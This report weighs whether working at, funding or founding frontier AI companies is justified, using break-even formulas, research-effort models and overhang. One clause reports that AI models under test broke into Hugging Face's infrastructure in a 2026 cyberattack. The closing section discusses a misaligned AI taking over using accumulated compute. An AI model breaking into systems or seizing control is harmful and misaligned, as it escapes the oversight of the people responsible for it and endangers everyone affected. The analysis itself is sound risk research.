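# Whether speeding up AI is justified when its current path is expected to do more harm than good

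## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Some of the researchers involved expect the attempt to end badly, and they still have to decide what to do with their own labour and money. Suppose a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, offers a job to an engineer who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. If she accepts, her work will probably bring better models a little sooner and may make them a little safer. Whether she should accept depends on how those two effects compare, and on whether an earlier arrival is a harm at all.

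People in roughly the engineer's position have made different choices. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that such technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and urged colleagues to consider doing the same (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger while still working there. He puts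 the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. His estimate and Carlsmith's are both compatible with a risk well below one half, so the engineer's case is harder than either of theirs.

The decision takes other forms. An investor or philanthropist decides whether to fund a frontier company, a founder whether to start one in the hope of being more careful than the incumbents, and an employee of such a company whether to stay. A researcher who has found a cheaper way to train models decides whether to publish it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds less obvious versions, such as persuading researchers, funders and hardware makers to stop advancing AI, or working at a company and withholding results that would help other developers move faster.

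### What "mostly harmful" can mean

When the engineer calls AI's present path mostly harmful, she might mean that catastrophe is more likely than not, which is a claim only about probability. She might instead mean that the path has negative expected value, which is to say that multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives a total below zero. For that claim, she also needs to know how good the good outcomes are and how bad the bad ones are.

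Either claim can be true without the other. If success is worth 10 and catastrophe is worth −100, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough to make the expected value negative. Carlsmith holds a view of this kind. He does not think that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) justify the risk of developing it with today's understanding of how to do so safely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive now should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe, since without superintelligence nearly all of them will die within decades. Someone who agrees with the engineer that catastrophe is likely could therefore still want to go ahead, by Bostrom's reasoning.

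She might also mean something milder, that AI will do serious damage from which people can recover. Examples would include lost jobs, large-scale fraud, and the 2026 cyberattack in which AI models under test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an existential catastrophe irrevocably destroys humanity's potential, which rules out any later recovery. After a recoverable harm, people can still repair the damage and change the rules.

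Each of these claims is incomplete until she says what she is comparing AI with. Bostrom objects to likening AI development to Russian roulette because the analogy assumes that not playing is safe, whereas he sees a choice between risky paths. People commonly use at least three comparisons, and they give different answers.

| What "mostly harmful" means | Compared with no AI | Compared with later AI | Compared with the same AI built by others |
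|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is more likely than not | Nearly the whole risk counts against AI | Only the risk that extra time would remove counts | Only the gap between one developer's risk and another's counts |
| Expected value is negative | Humanity would do better never to build it | Waiting may improve the odds, or may only postpone the loss | Building it may be the lesser evil |
| Harm is serious but recoverable | The benefits may still outweigh the harm | Harm, benefits and repair all come later | The better developer is the one who does less damage and repairs it sooner |

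The engineer cannot choose a world without AI, because the company and its competitors will stay in business if she refuses. Carlsmith's reasoning depends on this point. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will otherwise build it. He also thinks the situation would be worse if Anthropic did not exist, though he warns that anyone making this comparison has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Such comparisons use a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the contribution.

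Carlsmith also separates the company's effect from his own. A company might do net harm while one of its employees does good, so for him, deciding whether Anthropic does net harm would not settle whether to work there. The same is true for the engineer, who needs to compare what happens if she takes the job with what happens if she turns it down. The differences that matter for her decision are when very capable AI arrives and how likely it is to go well.

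### Acceleration and change of direction

Accelerating AI means making the same course of development happen earlier. Changing its direction means changing how likely it is to turn out well for a given arrival date. Making training runs faster is mostly acceleration, while finding a reliable test for deception in models is mostly a change of direction.

Much work on AI both speeds it up and makes it safer. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. The method made models easier to control, but it arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful and attracts more investment. The usual labels, capability work (which makes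 AI systems able to do more) and safety work (which makes them less likely to cause serious harm), therefore describe a job's purpose, which may differ from its effects. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies speed up progress, including those in marketing and fundraising. It considers avoiding work whose primary effect is acceleration a reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions where the work reduces more risk than it adds.

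The distinction is older than the debate about AI jobs, and Ord has worked it out most fully, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He pictures humanity's future as a curve of quality of life plotted against time. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the whole curve one year to the left. If the curve rises, people at almost every date are then better off than they would have been, which is the standard case for faster progress.

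Ord noticed that the case depends on how the curve ends. Here v₀ is the value of a year now, v₁ is the value of a year at the very end of humanity's future, and δ is the number of years by which progress is brought forward. If the end has a fixed calendar date, as it would if the sun burned out, people skip δ years at today's level and gain δ years at the final level, so the change in value is about (v₁ − v₀) × δ. If humanity's own activity brings about the end, for instance through an invention that destroys humanity soon after someone makes it, progress that comes δ years sooner brings the end δ years sooner too. People still skip δ years at today's level but gain none at the final level, so the change is about −v₀ × δ.

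If a year is worth 1 now and 10 at the end, advancing everything by a year gains 9 in the fixed-date case and loses 1 in the other. Someone unsure which case holds should then favour the advance as long as the fixed date has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. Ord offers this as a promising way to rescue the argument for progress, and he says explicitly that he does not claim advancing progress is bad. He objects that advocates of progress rarely mention the question their case depends on.

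He also considers a different kind of intervention, which he calls differential progress. It advances some things relative to others, and so changes where humanity is going as well as how soon it gets there. He concludes that if advancing everything turned out to be bad but advancing some parts of it was good, then advancing the remaining parts would probably be worse than advancing everything.

AI acceleration is lopsided in this way. When an engineer helps a company finish a model a month early, legislators do not pass laws any sooner, and alignment researchers do not automatically get their results sooner. An earlier arrival worsens the odds only to the extent that preparations fail to keep up, because if everything sped up together, the world would be as well prepared for AI as before.

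### Why a dangerous path does not settle the matter

Even if AI will probably end in catastrophe, it does not follow that speeding it up makes matters worse. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about whether to join a frontier company, comes close to making that inference. It advises refusal as a very strong default, because no company is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment and, without a dependable method for solving them, capability work "accelerates the extinction of humanity". Taken literally, those words mean only that extinction comes sooner. To show that the engineer's work also makes extinction more likely, the argument needs the premise that a later arrival of AI would give someone time to find the method. Many people accept that premise, but it needs its own evidence.

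Suppose the premise is false and the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent whether AI arrives in four years or in five. Bringing AI forward by a year then leaves the risk unchanged, but it still has effects that Ord's formulas can measure. With probability 0.6, people lose a year at today's level (v₀). With probability 0.4, they exchange that year for one at the end of a long future (v₁). The expected change in value is 0.4 × v₁ − v₀, which is positive if the later year is more than two and a half times as good as the present one. Acceleration can therefore do more good than harm even when catastrophe is more likely than not.

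On a path with a much lower risk, the chance of catastrophe might be 10 per cent if AI arrives this year and 5 per cent if it arrives next year. Speeding up AI by a year would then double the chance of catastrophe, so acceleration does more damage on this path than on the riskier one.

In his earlier book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called catastrophe from AI a step risk. According to the wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, a step risk comes from the transition to a new state, while a state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. Postponing a step makes it safer only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. State risks continue in the meantime, which is a reason for haste. Natural hazards are a weak reason, since Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, or less than a thousandth of a percentage point a year. Nuclear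 war and engineered pandemics are stronger reasons.

The level of risk matters to some decisions, such as a world government's choice of whether to build superintelligence at all. In Bostrom's calculations, which count only existing people, the best waiting time depends on both the initial risk and how fast safety work reduces it. When safety progress is very slow, launching earlier is usually better because waiting reduces the risk little. But if the risk is very high and hardly falls at all, never launching is best in his model. The engineer can only move the date slightly, and to judge whether she should, she needs to know how fast the risk falls with time.

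### The break-even rule

The value of time, k, is the number of percentage points by which the risk of catastrophe falls for each extra year before very capable AI arrives. It is net of any risk that other hazards add during the wait. Its size depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be.

Let R be the risk if the engineer stays away. If she joins, she brings arrival forward by δ years, which raises the risk by k × δ. She may also change AI's direction and so cut the risk by some amount g. The risk with her at the company is then

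R + k × δ − g.

This is lower than R only if g is greater than k × δ. R cancels from both sides, so someone who puts it at 90 per cent and someone who puts it at 5 per cent should demand the same g from her if they agree on k. If k is zero, any improvement in direction is enough. If k is negative, because waiting makes things worse, acceleration itself lowers the risk. The employees and executives who called in 2026 for slower development were in effect betting that k is positive.

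Suppose k is 2 percentage points a year and an engineer brings arrival forward by one day. She adds 0.02 ÷ 365 to the risk, or about 0.0055 of a percentage point. To offset this, she must cut the risk by the same amount, about 1 in 18,000, through a change of direction. About 11,000 reductions of that size would remove a 60 per cent risk.

Both δ and g are differences from the counterfactual. If the company would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the engineer is responsible only for the speed and safety she adds beyond what that person would have added. Ord makes a related point about historical breakthroughs. If someone else would have made a breakthrough later, its discoverer only brought it forward and did not permanently raise the pace of progress, however large the breakthrough looks. Most contributions to AI probably also just bring progress forward, so it makes sense to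 measure them in days.

The rule leaves out the benefit of reaching a good outcome sooner. This omission is small for someone who cares about the whole of humanity's future. Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, and its last years are not worth much more than the average year, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near-term risks. At 2 percentage points a year, the risk added by a year's acceleration is tens of thousands of times larger. The omission is serious for someone who counts only people alive now, since many of them will die during any delay.

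The examples in this report assume that very capable AI arrives in 4 years and that k is 2 percentage points a year. These are round numbers chosen to make contributions comparable, not forecasts, and no study has measured k. A reader who prefers a k of 1 can halve every threshold. On these figures, a day is about 1/1,460 of the time remaining, and a one-year delay would reduce a 60 per cent risk to 58 per cent. This straight-line estimate is suitable only for small shifts in the date. It implies that a thirty-year delay would reduce a 60 per cent risk to zero, but that isn't evidence that thirty years would be enough.

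## How much one contribution speeds AI up

How much safety the engineer must add to break even depends on δ, which is how much sooner very capable AI arrives because of her work. Almost any useful safety work makes up for a δ of a few minutes, but very little makes up for one of several months. Guesses in the public debate cover most of that range, partly because people seldom write down how they reached them.

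The estimate starts with the contributor's share of the field's effort and how strongly progress responds to extra effort. It then subtracts replacement, the share of the contribution that other people would have supplied anyway. If the contribution is large, the estimate also adds a race effect, the extra effort that rivals make in response.

### From effort to time

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a common economic model of research to AI. In slightly simplified notation, it is

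rate of progress = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of AI technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. The exponent λ reflects how much people working in parallel duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

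Suppose the field would reach very capable AI in T years, and someone adds a fraction s to its effort the whole way. At every level of technology, the field now moves (1 + s)^λ times as fast. For a small s that is about 1 + λ × s, so the journey takes T ÷ (1 + λ × s) years, which is close to T − λ × s × T. The contributor has saved about λ × s × T years. β has dropped out, since she has not made the remaining ideas any easier to find and has only helped the field get through them sooner. Allowing for replacement gives

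δ = λ × s × T × (1 − replacement).

Suppose the engineer is one of 10,000 researchers, λ is 0.5, four years remain and replacement is 0.8. Then δ is 0.5 × 0.0001 × 4 × 0.2, or 0.00004 of a year, which is about 21 minutes. If k is 2 percentage points a year, she adds 0.00008 of a percentage point to the risk. Her work offsets this if it lowers the risk by the same amount, which is 1 in 1.25 million.

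That is a very small number, and each of the inputs could be off by a large factor. For example, counting her as one ten-thousandth of the field assumes that everyone's results are shared, but companies keep many of theirs secret. If her results stay inside a company with 1,000 researchers, and that company is the first to build very capable AI, her share is 1 in 1,000 and she saves about three and a half hours. If another company builds it first without learning what she found, she saves nothing.

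A headcount also leaves out differences in ability. Tadepalli objects to the usual model because it assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. A researcher who supplied 1 per cent of the field's effective effort, and whose replacement would have supplied only 0.3 per cent, would bring arrival forward by about five days.

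Accounting for computing power, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Researchers need it to run experiments, and companies spend heavily on it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company chooses the cheapest mix of research inputs, each input's share of spending equals its share of the influence on total effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, one extra researcher in 10,000 would add only 1 part in 30,000 to the field's effort, and the estimate would fall from 21 minutes to seven. If λ comes from studies of labour alone, this correction could count the shortage of other inputs twice, since those studies may already reflect it.

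The derivation also assumes that effort grows because of progress. That is partly right, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more research. But some growth depends on the passage of time, since power stations and chip factories take years to build however good the models are. If effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration, and did so regardless of progress, most of the work would happen near the end. A contributor who kept a constant share of the effort would then save only about 40 per cent of the time that the formula gives. An engineer whose own effort stayed constant while the field's tripled every year would save about one minute.

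### How strongly progress responds to effort

Published figures for λ come mostly from research outside AI, and they disagree. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled estimates from many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 15 per cent. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates were higher in studies that measured effort by labour. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) interpret the low average as a sign that research is hard to do in parallel.

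The figure for software is higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, sets λ at about 0.4 for human labour, a number it takes from work by Erdil and colleagues on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. For money spent on hardware research it uses 0.14, because a 1 per cent rise in spending buys much less than 1 per cent more labour. On those figures, an investor who supplies 1 per cent of the field's research money speeds it up about a third as much as people who supply 1 per cent of its labour.

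Writers on AI often choose a still higher value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, uses 0.5 as an illustration and applies it to computing power, so quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. The value of 0.5 in the engineer's calculation is therefore within the published range, but no stronger claim can be made for it yet.

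| λ | Where the value comes from | One engineer (share 1 in 10,000, replacement 0.8) | New company (share 10%, replacement 0.5, no response from rivals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average across many fields | 8 minutes | 15 days |
| 0.4 | *GATE*, human labour | 17 minutes | 29 days |
| 0.5 | Value used in the worked examples | 21 minutes | 37 days |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 32 minutes | 55 days |

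Low values of λ look odd over large changes in effort. If λ were 0.4 at every scale, 1,000 researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a frontier company. The same value implies that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 working two and a half times as fast, which is easier to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore uses 0.75 as today's value and predicts that extra researchers will matter less and less as their number grows, until progress is limited by experiments that have to run one after another. Estimating a single contributor's effect requires only the value near the field's present size, but that value is not suitable for estimating what would happen if half the field resigned.

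### Why replacement is partial

If the engineer turns the job down, the company will offer it to someone else. Her refusal would still make a difference unless that person were just as good, started at once and came from outside the field.

A simple model of a labour market shows why some of the effort usually goes missing. When one person stays out, employers compete a little harder for the rest and pay rises slightly. Higher pay draws in more people, but it also leads some employers to hire fewer. If supply rises by a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, and demand falls by b per cent, then

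replacement = a ÷ (a + b).

Replacement is 0.8 when supply responds to pay four times as strongly as demand does. It is close to 1 for work that many people could learn quickly, and for jobs that a company will fill whatever they cost. It is much lower for rare skills, because higher pay mostly moves the few people who have them from one employer to another.

The fact that the company filled the job is therefore poor evidence that the field has fully replaced the engineer. Suppose the company's second choice leaves another frontier company to take the job. That company now has a vacancy, which it may fill by hiring from a third. The chain ends when an employer hires someone from outside AI, such as a physicist, or gives up and leaves the post empty. If the employer hires an outsider, the field has swapped the engineer for a newcomer, who will probably be less productive for a while. If the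 post stays empty, the field has lost a whole researcher, even though the company that made the original offer notices no difference.

Fast growth at frontier companies makes it harder to tell whether someone who turns down a job there would be replaced. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that total staff at these companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The companies may always be able to find somebody else, in which case people who decline would usually be replaced. They may equally be hiring every suitable person they can find, in which case each refusal leaves them one person short.

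The engineer's alternatives also matter. If she turned down one frontier company and joined another, the field would not lose her work. If she left safety research to take the job, her departure would start a chain of vacancies there too, and any gap it left would count against accepting.

People who refuse also become harder to replace as more of them refuse together. Ten engineers who resign in the same month may be easy to replace, but several thousand would exhaust the supply of trained substitutes. Adding up 10,000 separate contributions of 21 minutes gives about five months. That total badly understates how much 10,000 people could delay AI by acting together, because the 0.8 figure applies to one person leaving while everyone else stays.

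### A new company and its rivals

A founder's contribution is larger and less replaceable. Suppose a new company supplies 10 per cent of the field's research effort, and half of its people and money would otherwise have gone to existing frontier companies. With λ at 0.5 and four years left, the speedup δ is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1 years. If k is 2 percentage points per year, this speedup raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points.

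Competitors may then respond. They might release models earlier to keep customers, raise more money, or move staff from long-term projects to the next model. If r is the effort that they add, as a share of the field's total, then

δ = λ × T × [s × (1 − replacement) + r].

If rivals respond with 10 per cent more effort, they bring arrival forward by a further 0.5 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.2 year. Replacement does not reduce this part, because r includes only effort that nobody would have made without the newcomer. The company then brings very capable AI forward by 0.3 year in total and adds 0.6 of a percentage point to the risk. The founder needs three times the improvement in direction that would have been enough if nobody had reacted.

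In this example, the race effect outweighs the company's own work when r exceeds 5 per cent. The race effect also depends on how long the reaction lasts. If rivals worked harder for only one of the four years, their extra effort would bring arrival forward by 0.05 year. A newcomer could even reduce its rivals' effort by taking chips or investors they needed, but effort that only moves from one company to another should be counted once, under replacement. How hard rivals push depends partly on how closely they follow one another.

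The engineer can usually ignore the race effect. Competitors can't tell whether a company hired her or the next candidate, so they have nothing to react to. A researcher whose discovery leads to a striking new product is more like the founder.

### When AI systems do much of the research

By 2026 AI was doing some of the work of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from using Claude, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

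A productivity gain that applies equally to every researcher does not change the engineer's share of the effort, but it does shorten T. If AI help cut T from four years to two, a contribution that would have saved 21 minutes would save about 10 minutes. If AI systems also supplied half of all research effort themselves, her share would halve too, and she would save about five minutes.

Her share might shrink less than that, because research tasks depend on one another. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some of them, and people have to do the rest. Running more copies of an AI eventually achieves little, because the tasks it can't do limit the overall pace. An engineer who mostly writes routine code would then add less than a headcount suggests, while a colleague who decides which experiments are worth running might add more.

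Work on the research systems themselves can have much wider effects. Suppose AI agents supply half of a company's research effort and an engineer makes them 1 per cent more productive. The company's total effort rises by half a per cent, which is like adding five researchers to a company that would otherwise need 1,000. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that if automation makes research labour abundant, the main limit may become the ability to divide work among many agents and coordinate them. A better way of organising agents could then add far more than an extra agent would.

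AI that improves AI research could also produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in the number of people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would start if a one-point improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain, even if real, came over 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

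Tadepalli's conclusion is more open. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, and the result depended most on how quickly AI research becomes more efficient in using computing power. It occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. His model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could also stop such an acceleration.

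If a certain level of technology sets off the acceleration, reaching that level an hour sooner brings everything after it forward by an hour. Neither result means that an hour saved today will become a month. The acceleration does leave less time to save, because once progress that used to take years takes months, a person who adds 1 per cent to the field's effort can shorten only those months.

### Arguments over past accelerations

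In 2023 Conjecture, an alignment company, argued that people who worry about AI underestimate how much they speed it up. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure. Conjecture therefore thought an obvious idea could easily go unused for years, which in the formula means that replacement was lower than people assumed.

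Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. Conjecture says that players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread, and that the delay drastically slowed progress. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, doubted this. He thought that the technique caught on when models became capable enough to benefit from it, that researchers at the large companies had often discussed it, and that any delay barely affected when very capable AI would arrive. Conjecture replied that publication had led many groups to train models on step-by-step reasoning, and that the more impressive results attracted investment. The two accounts differ over what companies already knew in private, which outsiders cannot easily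 check.

Conjecture also argued that small advances compound. It drew AI progress as an exponential curve, with a second curve on which a slight early push led to dangerous AI much sooner. One commenter, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, pointed out that the "slight" push in the drawing amounted to between a third and a half of the time remaining. Others noted that compounding widens the gap in capability between the two curves but not the gap in time. If capability doubles every year, someone who raises it by 1 per cent today brings every later milestone forward by about five days.

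Conjecture replied with an analogy to money. A discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, growing at 20 per cent a year, leads to far more than $2 billion after ten years. That is correct, and the total would be about $12 billion, but the rest of the field's investment is growing as well, and the date of arrival depends on how long the field would have taken to reach the same point without the discovery. The critics were right about the mathematics. Conjecture's remaining argument is that an early success may bring in people and money that would otherwise have stayed away for good. The estimate should count that real increase in effort either as part of the contribution or as a race effect.

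Christiano thought early gains tend to shrink. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring the eventual arrival forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers take time however capable the models are. A δ of 0.1 year from early work might then end up as 0.05. This was his judgement, and he had no measurement to support it.

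In the same discussion, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the course of AI, described the group's unpublished data on AI and other technologies. Large advances did not seem to change the later rate of progress. If technology followed an underlying trend, progress should have slowed after a sudden breakthrough until the trend caught up. The data fit better with the idea that advances simply accumulate, so that a breakthrough brings all later ones forward, which counts somewhat against Christiano's view. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and that nobody had analysed it rigorously.

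People also disagree about how much releasing a product speeds AI up. In 2023 one critic of Anthropic guessed that competition from the company had brought very capable AI three to five months closer, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The critic thought that releasing a product some months early brings very capable AI closer by at least that many months, because it also brings investment sooner and draws more people into the field.

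The reply was that a product's release date only weakly affects when very capable AI arrives, because a company's researchers keep working while it holds a finished product back. If ChatGPT had come out later and GPT-4 on the same date, GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much, and the leading companies had enough money to continue at nearly full speed in the meantime. How much the earlier release mattered therefore depends on whether investment follows the quality of AI or the time since the public first noticed it. An earlier release also draws government attention sooner, which may offset part of the effect.

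The formula provides a rough check on the critic's guess. With λ at 0.5 and four years remaining, bringing arrival forward by three to five months requires adding between 12 and 21 per cent to the whole field's effort for all four years. Anthropic and its rivals' reaction to it might together have added that much, but an early product release alone is weak evidence that they did. The effect of one more competitor also probably fell after ChatGPT, because the existing companies already had strong reasons to hurry.

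### Safety work that raises capability

Safety work can speed up AI as a side effect, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano arguing that the method mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies could fix many of the obvious problems in cruder ways. As the method became more valuable, somebody also became more likely to develop it for commercial reasons.

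He was in effect arguing that other work would have replaced most of what the safety researchers contributed. Suppose that without them the method would have arrived a year later, and that the field would have moved 10 per cent more slowly during that year. In that case, the researchers brought AI forward by about five weeks. If imitation learning would have made up most of the difference, the figure is closer to one week. Conjecture accepted that something like the method would probably have appeared eventually, but objected to reasoning as if it would have appeared immediately.

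Christiano also proposed a way of estimating the side effects of safety research as a whole. He multiplied three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1 to 10 per cent.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capability by accident, compared with how much they would if they worked on it directly. He guessed 10 per cent.
- C is how much worse it is to speed up capability by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

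The harm is A × B × C, or 1 to 10 per cent of the good that the safety research does. He then lowered the figure to about 1 per cent, mainly because more chips and more experience with products also bring AI closer, alongside capability research. He added that avoiding every risky topic would greatly set back safety research. He estimated that giving up 30 per cent of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30 per cent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

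Most of the disagreement is about B. Christiano said that other people concerned with safety often put it near 1, and that some put it near 10 for the best alignment work. If B is 1, the harm is between 10 and 100 per cent of the benefit. If B is 10, the harm at least equals the benefit, and a safety researcher might do more good by stopping. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. For the engineer, a B of 0.1 would mean that moving from capability to safety work cuts the acceleration she causes from 21 minutes to about two.

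Conjecture replied that it worried less about accidental side effects than about people who advance capability on purpose and justify it as helping alignment. Christiano also considered deliberate acceleration the more important issue. An average for all safety research does not help much with that case. Someone who trains a more powerful model to study it is fully doing capability work, so her B is close to 1 by design.

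In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into a single number, then checked how closely safety test results followed that number across many language models. Scores for truthfulness and for knowledge of ethics rose strongly with general capability. On tests of whether models lack knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models did worse. A researcher who improves a model's score for truthfulness or knowledge of ethics may therefore have done little more than make the model more capable. However, the correlations do not give a value for B, because they compare finished models and do not show how any particular piece of research affected the field's pace.

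How much a contribution speeds AI up probably varies a great deal between projects. A method that makes models follow instructions better is worth money to every company that sells models, so companies adopt it quickly and build on it. A test for hidden deception has less commercial value, and a company that uses it may find a reason to delay a release.

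## Whether arriving sooner makes AI more dangerous

In the break-even rule, k is the harm from each year by which the engineer brings very capable AI forward. If k is 2 percentage points, speeding AI up by a year does serious harm. Many people who work on AI reject that figure. Some think an extra year before very capable AI arrives would achieve almost nothing. Others think slowing down now would make AI arrive more abruptly later, in which case k could be negative.

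### What an extra year could buy

In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith starts from the fact that safety research takes time. If developers build each new generation of models before they know how to keep it safe, they will eventually build one that destroys humanity. He expects AI systems to take over much of this research because human alignment researchers are few and slow. But how much those systems achieve will still depend on how long they have.

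Other preparations take time too. Testers need weeks or months with a finished model, and a company rushing to build the next one will give them less time. Legislators have to draft and pass a law, and then somebody has to hire inspectors. Voters need to see what the technology does before they can decide what they want done about it. International agreements probably take longest, since each government will want a way to check that the others are complying.

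A year could also be used to make a later slowdown possible. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take no firm view on whether pacing will be necessary, but they recommend preparing for it now with measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

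A small reduction in the risk from AI is enough to justify a year's delay. Carlsmith assumes that other hazards, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity's prospects each year, and that safe superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from AI is 60 per cent, the chance of a good outcome is 40 per cent, and waiting a year lowers it by 0.1 per cent of that, or 0.04 of a percentage point. Someone who also counts the people who die during the wait would need a larger reduction in AI risk, which Carlsmith puts somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point for each year of delay. Carlsmith thinks safety research would easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

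That is his judgement, and the other hazards may grow in the meantime. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, each year of waiting becomes more dangerous than the one before. He objects to advocates who would wait for a formal proof of safety, since at some point another year of waiting would add more risk than it removes.

### Grace's case for slowing down

In 2022, few people who feared extinction from AI took seriously the idea of slowing it down. Grace thought they were applying a double standard, because they had spent years on alignment despite its enormous difficulty but dismissed slowing down because it looked difficult. She had no strong view on any particular measure, but her first guess was a strong "probably" on whether some version was worth trying.

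Much of her case concerns whether AI can be slowed. Societies have held back many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Other inventions sit idle without anyone opposing them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. She also criticises the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless.

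Grace's examples are good evidence that people can slow a technology down, but much weaker evidence that they should. The vaccine ban may have caused a great many deaths. Grace also lists several reasons she had heard for thinking fast progress is safer: it might be smoother, it might use up gains that would otherwise come later, and safety work might achieve little until dangerous AI is close.

### Overhang

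The worry about smoothness concerns overhang, meaning unused computing power or ideas that would let progress jump once a slowdown ends. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Governments or companies limit the size of training runs.
2. Factories go on making chips and researchers go on finding more efficient methods, but nobody may use them to train larger models.
3. The limit expires, or a developer breaks it.
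4. Developers use the accumulated chips and methods all at once, and the next model is far more capable than the last.

Suppose that every year the computing power available for the largest training run triples and better methods make each unit of it twice as effective. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. After a two-year limit, a developer could train a model with 36 times as much effective computing power as the previous one. Without the limit, at least one model would have come in between, and people would have had about a year to find out what was wrong with it.

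In a related objection to Grace's proposal, alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that more computing power and more efficient methods would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because it could use both when it arrived.

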